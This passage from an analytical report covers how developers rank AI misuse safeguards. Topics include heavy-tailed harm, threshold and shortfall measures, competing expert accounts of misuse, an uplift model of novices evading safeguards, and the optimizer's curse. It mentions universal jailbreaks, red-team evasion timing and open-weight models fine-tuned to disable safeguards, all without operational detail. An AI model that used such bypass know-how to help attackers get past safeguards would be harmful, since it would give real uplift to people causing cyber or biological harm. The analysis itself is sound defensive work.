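The most common response is to assume a maximum. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes two ways to do this, cutting the distribution off at some level or replacing its far end with a lighter tail. Some maximum must exist, because the world's money and population are finite. But Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results.

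For the everyday and catastrophe safeguards, suppose that the smallest attack causes $100,000 of harm and that α is 0.7, in line with the cyber estimates. If an attack would cause more harm than the limit, the analyst counts its harm as equal to the limit.

| Limit on harm per attack | Average harm per attack | Share from the worst 1% | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.4 million | 40% | Everyday safeguard |
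| $1 billion | $5.0 million | 71% | Catastrophe safeguard |
| $100 billion | $20.8 million | 93% | Catastrophe safeguard |

The order reverses at a limit of about $174 million. A company that counts only its own potential losses might reasonably use a lower limit, since it can't lose more than everything it owns. A regulator has to count harm to everyone and would use a much higher limit, so the two could rank the safeguards differently even if they agreed on every fact about attackers.

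A limit can also reverse the order when the average is finite. At α = 1.1, the worst 1% of attacks account for 66% of expected harm without a limit but 46% with a $1 billion limit, so the everyday safeguard moves into first place.

### Probabilities of exceeding a threshold

An analyst can report the probability that harm exceeds some amount instead of an average, and SaferAI's researchers suggest decision-makers may prefer this. The probability is defined for every value of α and can be fairly stable across models of the tail. Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% probability that at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would occur between 1968 and 2007. That range is about threefold, while an estimate of expected harm from a heavy-tailed distribution may have no upper limit.

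The ranking now depends on the threshold. The catastrophe safeguard stops 0.6% of all attacks, all of them among the worst 1%. The everyday safeguard stops 60% of the attacks that exceed the threshold but are not in the worst 1%. The two therefore stop the same number of attacks above the threshold when 2% of all attacks would exceed it. The everyday safeguard ranks first if the threshold is lower, and the catastrophe safeguard ranks first if it is higher.

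The worst 2% of attacks each cause more than $1.4 million of harm at α = 1.5, and more than $27 million at α = 0.7, where the tail is heavier. If the threshold is $10 million, the catastrophe safeguard ranks first at α = 1.5 and the everyday safeguard ranks first at α = 0.7. A heavier tail favours the catastrophe safeguard when the analyst compares expected harm, but here it favours the everyday safeguard because many attacks outside the worst 1% also exceed $10 million.

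This measure ignores how far an attack exceeds the threshold. An $11 million attack and an $11 billion attack count equally, so a safeguard that prevents a few $11 million attacks can rank above one that prevents slightly fewer $11 billion attacks. A threshold is easiest to justify when it marks a real change in consequences, such as the loss that would bankrupt the developer or exhaust its insurance.

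### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Unlike the probability of exceeding a threshold, it depends on how bad those cases are. The analyst has to choose what fraction of cases to include.

The table below compares the measures at α = 1.5, again with a smallest attack of $100,000. It covers all attempted attacks and counts a stopped attack as causing no harm.

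| Measure | No safeguard | Everyday safeguard | Catastrophe safeguard | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | $300,000 | $159,000 | $261,000 | Everyday |
| Chance of more than $1 million | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | Everyday |
| Chance of more than $10 million | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.04% | Catastrophe |
| Average of the worst 20% | $877,000 | $665,000 | $692,000 | Everyday |
| Average of the worst 5% | $2.21 million | $1.93 million | $1.52 million | Catastrophe |

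The order by expected shortfall reverses when the analyst includes about the worst 16% of cases. The fraction of cases to include has to depend on how much the decision-maker cares about extreme outcomes, because no fact about the attacks determines it. An analyst who chose it after seeing the results could put either safeguard first.

Expected shortfall also doesn't solve the problem of an infinite average, because the average of the worst 5% is infinite too if α is 1 or below. The analyst then has to assume a maximum harm to get a finite result. At α = 0.7, the ranking by expected shortfall would therefore depend on both that maximum and the fraction of outcomes averaged.

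## What if experts disagree about how misuse leads to harm?

Experts can agree on the numbers in a model of misuse, such as the tail exponent and the attacker mix, and still disagree about the model itself, meaning who causes the harm, what holds them back and what AI changes for them. Health economists call doubt about the numbers parameter uncertainty and doubt about the model structural uncertainty. Jackson, Bojke and colleagues (2011) note in *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* that analysts usually explore structural choices only informally, by showing results for a few alternative scenarios.

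### Why drawing random inputs isn't enough

A simulation that draws each input from its range tests uncertainty about the inputs but not about the structure of the model. Murray and colleagues build each risk model as a network of steps in an attack, draw a value for every step and calculate the result. Such networks normally include a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero for simplicity, so none of their draws includes an attack by such a route.

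Leaving out a route to harm can matter more than getting a probability wrong. Suppose an attacker needs a dangerous biological agent, and the analyst models one way to get it, with a 10% chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists several ways, including synthesising the agent, taking it from a culture collection and isolating it from the environment. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A safeguard that closes one route removes all the risk in the single-route model. In the three-route model, it lowers the chance only to 19%, removing about 30% of the risk, even though each route has the same chance of success in both models.

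### Three accounts of misuse

AI can raise the number of attacks, the share that succeed or the damage each one does. Experts disagree about which of these matters most and for whom.

Some experts hold that most would-be attackers lack time and knowledge, and that AI supplies both. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds for chemical and biological weapons reflect this view. As quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's threshold covers significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats.

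Others expect most of the harm to come from skilled attackers who can now carry out more attacks. OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk fits this view because it covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Murray and colleagues similarly distinguish increases in the quality of attacks from increases in their quantity. If AI systems come to run attacks on their own, the number of attacks may depend on the systems' capabilities and hardly at all on the number of criminals.

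On the switching account, attackers treat one company's model as one tool among many. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models actors who compare a capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and rules that raise the cost delay this only for a limited time. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Developers accept part of this account. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, says that its measures protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

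The accounts can all be partly true, and SaferAI's mixed results on weak and strong attackers give little reason to favor one account over the others. In two scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, current AI didn't raise attackers' chance of success. One was data theft by attackers near the bottom of the skill scale, and the other was espionage by attackers at the top.

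*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year of cyber harm, 73% of it from the two lowest of five tiers of attacker. The other three tiers account for 27%, well below the two-thirds share at which restricted access overtakes the filter in the running example. But the researchers describe the dominance of low-skill attacks as a modelling choice, and their model leaves out what AI does for defenders. They think defensive AI is most mature against low-skill attacks such as phishing. If it cancelled 75% of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the other tiers' share would rise to about 60%. Defensive AI would have to cancel about 82% of that harm for restricted access to rank first.

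### The novice account as a set of equations

Clymer and colleagues turn the novice account into what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds with safeguards in place. Their example is a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. They assume that the chance of success depends on how long the novice keeps trying, and that safeguards work by using up that time.

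Experts first estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the expected damage from each success, D. They also estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend, as a distribution f(t). Then they draw three time-cost curves, each giving the probability of success after an attacker has spent time t. The curve p_none(t) is for people working without the assistant, p_pre(t) for people using an assistant with no safeguards, and p_post(t) for people using the assistant with its safeguards. For any of the three curves:

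risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk calculated with p_none. The paper's equation for risk without the assistant uses p_pre, but under the paper's definitions it should use p_none. With p_pre, the uplift would be negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

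The developer finds p_post from its timed red-team test, which gives E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The novice knows as much at the end either way, so:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success does $5 million of damage. Novices give up after 50 to 150 days, with an average of 100. Their chance of success rises by 0.2 percentage points a day with an unprotected assistant and by 0.05 points without one. The average chances are 20% and 5%, so the annual risk is $10 million with the unprotected assistant and $2.5 million without it.

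Now suppose novices make two requests a day and each request takes an extra 0.75 days to get past the safeguards. A day's worth of requests then takes 2.5 days, so the average chance of success falls to 8% and the annual risk falls to $4 million. The safeguards remove $6 million of risk, and the uplift is $1.5 million. In the running example's terms, novices' bypass probability is 0.4.

The model rests on six assumptions:

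1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, and spend extra time evading the safeguards.
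6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answered requests a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that an analyst can make them all conservative so that the model overstates the risk. The fifth assumption can instead make the model understate the risk when safeguards are strong. If evading the safeguards stretched each day's work to five days, the model would put the annual risk at $2 million, which is less than the $2.5 million with no assistant. A real novice would stop using the assistant before that point, so no safeguard on it can remove more than the $7.5 million of annual risk that the unprotected assistant adds.

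### What happens when the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. Novices already at work keep their progress and then advance as fast as if the assistant had never had safeguards.

In the worked example, a novice 50 days into an attempt has a 4% chance of success when the jailbreak appears. Thirty days later the chance is 10%, compared with 6.4% if the safeguards had kept working. Risk climbs gradually because attempts take months of work. In the paper's simulation, risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak's release. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of finding that risk will exceed the threshold, so it has about two months to notice.

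The three-month delay comes from example inputs and assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A jailbreak that spread on social media would probably attract more people. The delay also depends on attacks being slow, and the researchers note that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm in days. SaferAI estimated 200 attempts a year for a ransomware gang, or roughly one every two days, so a developer worried about ransomware can't count on a similar delay.

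### Which safeguards the model favours

In the uplift model, safeguards can reduce risk only by taking up a misuser's time, so the model favours safeguards that slow every request. Suppose a vetting scheme delays a novice by 30 days, the time needed to get a false identity, and adds no delay after that. Average useful time falls from 100 days to 70, and the scheme removes $3 million of risk, half as much as the safeguards that slow every request. If the scheme also deterred half the novices, it would remove $6.5 million, but the model holds the number of attempts fixed unless the analyst changes it by hand.

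A jailbreak that makes the assistant less accurate also reduces risk in the model only if an analyst first converts the errors into lost days. Clymer and colleagues do allow for measures outside the assistant, such as hardening infrastructure, which the analyst can enter as lower damage or a lower chance of success.

The model leaves out skilled attackers. It also leaves out other companies' AI systems, so it can't show blocked attackers switching to them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the approach as one of several ways to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

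The model's conservative assumptions also make more sense for its original purpose, checking whether risk stays below a threshold, than for a ranking. For instance, the red team may answer the easiest requests first, which makes evasion look quicker than it would be for a novice who needs answers in a particular order. If an analyst then compares a filter tested this way with a vetting scheme scored on best guesses, the conservative assumptions make only the filter look worse.

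### Averaging over the accounts

In the running example, the novice account corresponds to the novice-heavy case and the skilled-attacker account to the skilled-heavy case. For the switching account, suppose the mix is novice-heavy, and 90% of blocked novice harm and 10% of blocked skilled harm return through other tools.

| Account | Filter removes | Restricted access removes | Cheaper per unit |
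|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 76 units ($26,316 each) | 65 units ($46,154 each) | Filter |
| Skilled-attacker | 34 units ($58,824 each) | 65 units ($46,154 each) | Restricted access |
| Switching | 10.8 units ($185,185 each) | 16.9 units ($177,515 each) | Restricted access |

Restricted access ranks first under two of the three accounts, but that count ignores how likely each account is and how much is at stake under it. Suppose the developer gives the novice account a probability of 0.5, the skilled-attacker account 0.3 and the switching account 0.2. The filter then removes an expected 0.5 × 76 + 0.3 × 34 + 0.2 × 10.8 = 50.36 units, at $39,714 each. Restricted access removes 55.38 units at $54,171 each, so the filter ranks first.

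With weights of 0.1 on the novice account, 0.7 on the skilled-attacker account and 0.2 on the switching account, restricted access still removes 55.38 units at the same cost, because it works equally well under the novice and skilled-attacker accounts. The filter removes only 33.56 units, at $59,595 each, and ranks second. If the switching account's weight stays at 0.2, the order changes when the novice account's weight falls below 0.18. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that the novice account should have a weight above 0.18.

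The analyst should run each expert's model separately and average the results, rather than averaging the inputs. If one expert pictures novices making 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and another pictures professionals making 10 attempts with a 50% success rate, they expect 10 and 5 successes a year, an average of 7.5. Averaging the inputs first gives 505 attempts at a 25.5% success rate, or about 129 successes, far more than either expert expects.

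Murray and colleagues, who break an attack into small steps, warn of a related problem. If experts imagine different mechanisms for a step, their combined estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. The paper's simulation reduces this risk by taking all the values in each draw from a single expert.

### Where the weights come from

In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is the probability that it is true given the evidence. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each model, multiplies it by the probability of the data if that model were true, and rescales the results to add up to one:

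weight of model k = P(k) × P(data | k) / Σ over models j of P(j) × P(data | j)

Suppose the developer starts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then investigates ten equally harmful misuse incidents from before it had any safeguard and finds that skilled attackers carried out six. Under both the novice and switching accounts, skilled attackers should cause 20% of incidents, compared with 80% under the skilled-attacker account, so this result is 16 times as probable under the skilled-attacker account. That account's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.87, and the other two fall to 0.09 and 0.04. Restricted access now costs $47,430 per unit and the filter $54,091, which reverses their original order.

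The incidents don't help the developer choose between the novice and switching accounts, because both predict the same mix of attackers. Their weights stay in the ratio of 5 to 2 however many incidents the developer investigates. To tell the accounts apart, the developer would need to follow blocked attackers to other companies' tools.

Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost effectiveness models*, recommend estimating the weight of evidence for each model structure where data exist to test it. Such data mostly don't exist for AI misuse, and the incidents that come to light may be unrepresentative because skilled attackers are better at staying hidden. The weights therefore stay close to the priors, which are opinions.

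Collecting expert opinions formally, as is done for estimates of single factors, is one way to improve them. *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty* (Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel, 2006) proposes this for medical models. But the weight given to an account is harder to check than an estimated attack rate, because no later count of attacks will show that the skilled-attacker account had a 30% chance of being true.

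### Objections to averaging

Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models in the set is true, and when none is, more data can make the answer worse. Suppose, leaving out the switching account, that skilled attackers cause 60% of incidents. After 100 incidents, 60 of them by skilled attackers, the data are about a trillion times as probable under the skilled-attacker account as under the novice account. The average therefore puts nearly all its weight on the skilled-attacker account, which implies that the filter removes 34 units and ranks second by cost per unit. The filter actually removes 48 units at $41,667 each and ranks first.

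Stacking, a method designed for this problem, chooses the weights that make the combined models predict unseen data as accurately as possible, rather than trying to identify the true model. Here, it would give the novice account about a third of the weight and the skilled-attacker account two-thirds, because that combination predicts 60% skilled incidents. The filter's average is then (76 + 2 × 34) / 3 = 48 units, which is correct. The match is exact only because the true mix lies between the two accounts. Stacking also needs a record of outcomes to predict, so it is least useful to developers with few incidents.

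No set of weights can correct for a mechanism that every expert's model leaves out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats different kinds of attack as separate for transparency, but notes that ransomware gangs can use stolen passwords. Suppose that in the skilled-heavy case, 30% of the skilled attackers' harm depends on passwords that novices steal with the AI's help. Stopping novices would then prevent some of the skilled attackers' harm too. If the gangs had no other source of passwords, the filter would remove about 51 units at $39,002 each and restricted access about 70 at $42,577, so the filter would rank first even in the skilled-heavy case.

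Near-duplicate models cause a different distortion. With equal weights on the three accounts, the filter ranks first at $49,669 per unit, against $61,267 for restricted access. Suppose separate teams then publish versions of the skilled-attacker account for ransomware, espionage, data theft and sabotage, all with the same result. If the analyst weights the resulting six models equally, restricted access ranks first at $52,648, against $53,860 for the filter, although nobody has learned anything new about attackers. The usual remedy is to weight the accounts first, then divide each account's weight among its versions. Stacking also helps, since a copy of a model doesn't improve the combined prediction.

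Averaging can also hide disagreement about whether to buy a safeguard at all. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the filter has an expected net benefit of about $3 million a year. That average combines gains of $5.6 million under the novice account and $1.4 million under the skilled-attacker account with a loss of $0.9 million under the switching account, on which neither safeguard is worth its price. If analysts report results by model, as in the table above, readers can apply their own weights and see that some experts would buy nothing. Reporting by model doesn't choose a safeguard, though, so a developer who refuses to assign weights needs another rule, such as preferring an option that does acceptably under every model.

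### Turning the disagreement into numbers

Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel object that neither separate scenarios nor averaging shows how large the structural uncertainty is or what evidence would resolve it. *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) describes an alternative, which is to build one larger model in which the disputed choice is itself an uncertain input. In *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, a later review of four medical models, Bojke, Claxton and colleagues conclude that only this approach can inform a decision about whether to pay for more research.

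All three accounts in the running example use the same formula for risk removed, with different parameter values. The novice account differs from the skilled-attacker account only in h, the skilled share of harm, and from the switching account only in substitution. An analyst can therefore ask experts about h and substitution separately instead of asking which account they believe.

Separating the two also reveals a combination that the three accounts leave out. If skilled attackers cause 80% of the harm and novices do most of the switching, the filter removes only 16.2 units at $123,457 each, which is above the developer's limit of $100,000 per unit. Restricted access removes 48.1 units at $62,370 each, well below the limit. Averaging over the three accounts gives this combination no weight, although an expert could accept the skilled-attacker account of who causes the harm and the switching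 account of who switches.

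## Why does the safeguard with the best estimate disappoint?

Suppose the analyst has settled on inputs and a model, and has one estimate of the risk each safeguard removes. If the developer buys the safeguard with the best estimate, it will on average remove less risk than estimated, even if the analyst's estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

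The safeguard with the best estimate disappoints because it was chosen for its estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and a safeguard is more likely to rank first if its error makes it look better than it is. A developer who picks the top-ranked safeguard is therefore selecting partly for quality and partly for favorable error, which doesn't improve how the safeguard performs in use.

### The proof and the size of the effect

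Let μ be a safeguard's true value and V the estimate of it. Call the safeguard the developer chooses k, and the one that is truly best m. The chosen safeguard has the highest estimate, so V_k is at least V_m. The best safeguard has the highest true value, so μ_m is at least μ_k. Therefore:

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m

The left side is the developer's disappointment. The right side is the error in the estimate for the truly best safeguard, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the disappointment averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the disappointment averages exactly zero only if the developer is certain to choose the best safeguard.

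Smith and Winkler's first example has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for other numbers of options: 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for 30 options. The count should include every option the analyst estimated and discarded, since any of them could have had the highest estimate if its error had been different.

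Disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. When the true values differ, the option with the best estimate is often the one that is actually best. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, but an error in their simulation made the published disappointments too small. The figures below come from their 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
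|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the correct figure is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. A developer facing this gap makes the right choice nearly three times out of four but still expects too much from the chosen safeguard.

Errors in estimates of risk removed are usually multiplicative, so the logarithm is the natural scale. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good safeguards, and the natural log of each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the estimates then fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, which is more accurate than published estimates of expected harm from ransomware. The log estimate for the safeguard with the best estimate is too high by 1.54 on average, so the estimate itself is too high by a factor of e^1.54, or about 4.7,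 in geometric mean.

This can lead a developer to buy a safeguard it should have refused. If all ten safeguards really cost $200,000 per unit of risk removed, the one with the best estimate will typically appear to cost about $43,000. A developer willing to pay up to $100,000 per unit would buy it.

The effect is smaller with only two safeguards. In the running example, the filter and restricted access both cost $46,154 per unit when skilled attackers cause two-thirds of the harm. If the log errors in their estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, whichever safeguard ranks first will typically appear to cost about $34,800 per unit.

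The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes analysts too optimistic about their choice but doesn't make the choice itself a bad one. That is right when the analyst knows every option equally well, but when some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice itself is also worse.

### Why thinly tested safeguards gain most

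A noisy estimate can overestimate by more than a precise one. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, shows how much this matters with a simulation of 30 charitable programmes. The true number of lives saved per million dollars varies across programmes with a standard deviation of 100. Fifteen programmes are well studied, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The other fifteen are speculative, and their errors have a standard deviation of 200, but they are no better on average.

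In 93% of ten thousand runs, a speculative programme had the highest estimate, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes and funded whichever other programme had the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

New safeguards are like the speculative programmes. Suppose a developer has ten new ideas for vetting customers, each of which really stops 65% of attempts, and a red team makes 20 attempts against each. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the best of the ten results will be about 81%. That will usually look better than the result for an established safeguard that stops 75% of attempts and has been tested on 500. If the red team had made 500 attempts against each new idea, the best result would be about 68%, and the established safeguard would correctly rank first.

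An estimate can be noisy because the safeguard is new, as well as because the test is small. Red teams know the standard attacks on a familiar safeguard but have to invent attacks on a new one. An early test may miss an important attack, so the estimate for a new safeguard may well be too favourable even before anyone selects the safeguard with the best estimate.

### Errors that estimates share

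The figures so far assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler use a simple case to show how correlation between errors changes the result. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, the chosen option's estimate is always too high.

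Estimates for different safeguards share the same base rate and damage per attack, so their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose ten safeguards are equally good, and their log errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.75 between any two. The safeguard with the best estimate then looks about 2.2 times better than it is, compared with 4.7 times if the errors were independent. An analyst who corrects for this overestimate as if the errors were independent will therefore correct too much.

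Errors that only some of the safeguards share are more troublesome. If one lenient red team tested all the new safeguards, they will all look better than they are and move up the ranking together.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a judgement made before seeing the estimate about how good such options usually are. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then:

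shrunken estimate = w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one. Noisy estimates therefore move further towards the prior mean, which can reverse the ranking of the safeguards.

Suppose the prior on the log scale has a mean of 0, which represents a typical safeguard, and a standard deviation of 1. A new safeguard has an estimate of 2.0 with an error of 2, and an established one has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.5. At face value, the new safeguard is 7.4 times as good as a typical one, and the established safeguard is 2.7 times as good. The weights on the two estimates are 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the estimates shrink to 0.4 and 0.8. The established safeguard now ranks first, at 2.2 times as good as a typical one, compared with 1.5 times for the new safeguard.

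Those figures are medians. A wide spread on a log scale includes some chance of a very large success, which raises the average above the median. The average multiples are about 2.5 for the established safeguard and 2.2 for the new one, so the established safeguard still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin than with the medians.

If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the curse. The shrunken estimate is the average true value of all safeguards that would have produced the same evidence, so the safeguard with the highest one does not disappoint on average. Choosing by shrunken estimates also does at least as well on average as choosing by raw ones. In titotal's simulation, a well-studied programme ranked first after the correction about 90% of the time, and the choice between the two types was right about 75% of the time.

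The correction can also reverse the order in the running example. In the skilled-heavy case, the filter removes 17 units per $1 million and restricted access removes 21.7. Suppose these figures are estimates. Red teams have attacked the filter for months, so the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 units per $1 million. Hardly anyone has tested the vetting scheme for restricted access, so the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10. The analyst's prior is that safeguards remove 10 units per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

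| | Raw estimate (units per $1 million) | Weight on the estimate | Shrunken estimate | Cost per unit after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 17.0 | 0.8 | 15.6 | $64,103 |
| Restricted access | 21.7 | 0.2 | 12.3 | $81,081 |

The filter moves into first place. It also has the higher net benefit after shrinking, at $1.12 million a year against $0.7 million.

### Where does the prior come from?

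The reversal depends on an invented prior mean of 10 units per $1 million. If typical safeguards removed more than about 15.4 units per $1 million, restricted access would keep its lead. So the developer needs to know whether a typical safeguard costs more or less than about $65,000 per unit removed.

Other fields can answer this kind of question from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* uses trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and finds that the usual estimates are considerably too optimistic among trials that reached statistical significance. Simpson, an education researcher at Durham University, adjusted for the winner's curse across all the projects run by the UK's Education Endowment Foundation. At Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) learned the prior from the company's past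 experiments. They also let the amount of shrinkage vary with each experiment's characteristics, which limits the damage when the prior is wrong.

AI safeguards have no comparable record. Developers have published bypass tests, but nobody has observed how much harm a safeguard prevented. The analyst has to use a reference class from another field, such as conventional security controls or the crime-prevention projects that researchers have checked for displacement, and each class would give a different prior.

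Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the safeguards on the list. The prior mean is the average of the estimates, and the prior's standard deviation is the spread that remains after allowing for error. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, warn that the spread is hard to estimate from only a few options. With 30 normally distributed estimates, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the measured value. With two, it runs from a fifth of the measured value to about a thousand times it. A developer choosing between a filter and a vetting scheme therefore learns almost nothing about the prior from the two estimates.

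titotal notes that heavy-tailed errors make the curse worse, while heavy-tailed true effects make it milder. For safeguards against rare catastrophes, both the errors and the true effects probably have heavy tails, but the formula above assumes that neither does.

A prior that is too wide also corrects only part of the curse. As the standard deviation of the prior grows, w approaches 1 for every safeguard and the shrunken ranking returns to the raw one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers overly wide priors the usual case, since people who know little tend to choose priors wider than the true spread.

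### Does a shrunken ranking just restate the prior?

In the example, four-fifths of the weight in the estimate for restricted access falls on a number the analyst chose before anyone tested the safeguard. A former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the data for a Bayesian correction don't exist in most cases where donors face the curse. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suspects that at worst the correction hides old mistakes.

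This objection applies more to some lists of safeguards than to others. If all the safeguards have the same prior mean and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage pulls them together but keeps them in the order given by the evidence. The prior affects the order most when the analyst gives different kinds of safeguard different prior means. With a weight of 0.2 on the evidence, a gap of 1 between two prior means outweighs any gap of less than 4 between the estimates. An analyst who already believes that vetting works better than filtering will then almost certainly rank vetting first.

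Ranking safeguards by their raw estimates also assumes a prior, a flat one on which a safeguard a thousand times better than any yet built is as plausible as an ordinary one. Few people believe that, but analysts who use raw estimates never have to defend it. Critics can challenge an explicit prior, and like any other input it has a break-even value, such as the $65,000 per unit above. If the parties' priors fall on both sides of that value, they can use the whole set of priors in the decision.

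This seems a good answer to anyone who would go back to the raw ranking, but it doesn't make the prior any better informed. When the weight on the evidence is 0.2, the result depends mostly on judgement.

GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, partly because of these difficulties, and it believes its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces the effect. It does discount some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13 because their main benefit rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. As titotal points out, adding a full correction for the curse would partly count the same doubt twice. But titotal isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's position, because a programme that remains far more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny is still more likely to get a lucky estimate. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint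 you* would rather compare several independent lines of evidence than shrink a single calculation.

### Testing the winner again

Another correction, which needs no prior, is for the developer to choose a safeguard using one set of tests and then estimate its value from a second, independent set. The errors in the second set played no part in the choice, so they don't favour the winner. In the example of the ten vetting ideas, the winner appears to stop 81% of attempts in the first round, but another 20 attempts against it would give an estimate of 65% on average.

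Holding back data to estimate the chosen safeguard's value leaves less data for choosing it. Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss by splitting the data in two, choosing a safeguard on each half, estimating that safeguard's value on the other half, and averaging the two estimates.

Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and found that the best method depends on the decision-maker's goal. For estimating the value of the winning treatment, cross-fitting removed most of the bias when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. For picking the better treatment, the uncorrected estimates from the full data did best throughout. So if the safeguards are tested equally thoroughly, a developer can reasonably use all its results to choose one, then pay for a fresh test of that safeguard before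 putting a figure for its value in the budget.

### Why a second test may not be enough

Most analysts don't correct for the curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers, published over ten years in the journal *Management Science*, that estimate a model from data, use it to choose a policy and report how much the policy improves matters. Of these, 53 valued the policy using a model instead of observed outcomes, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the policy and to value it. Only five papers made any correction. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the policy having been selected.

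Many of the papers defended their results by saying that the model was accurate or stable. Bastani and colleagues prove that a model can be both and still lead to a very bad choice when someone optimises with it. Their argument can be illustrated with invented numbers for a filter whose strictness runs from 0 to 1. The attacks it prevents rise in proportion to strictness, reaching 100 a year at 0.99, then fall to zero at 1 because every attacker has moved to another tool. An analyst with unlimited data from filters of every strictness fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is only about 6 attacks, but it predicts 99.5 prevented attacks at a strictness of 1. The developer therefore chooses the strictest filter, which prevents no attacks.

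Splitting the data doesn't help here, because fitting the model to either half gives the same line. The error comes from the shape of the model, and the developer has chosen the point where that shape is most wrong.

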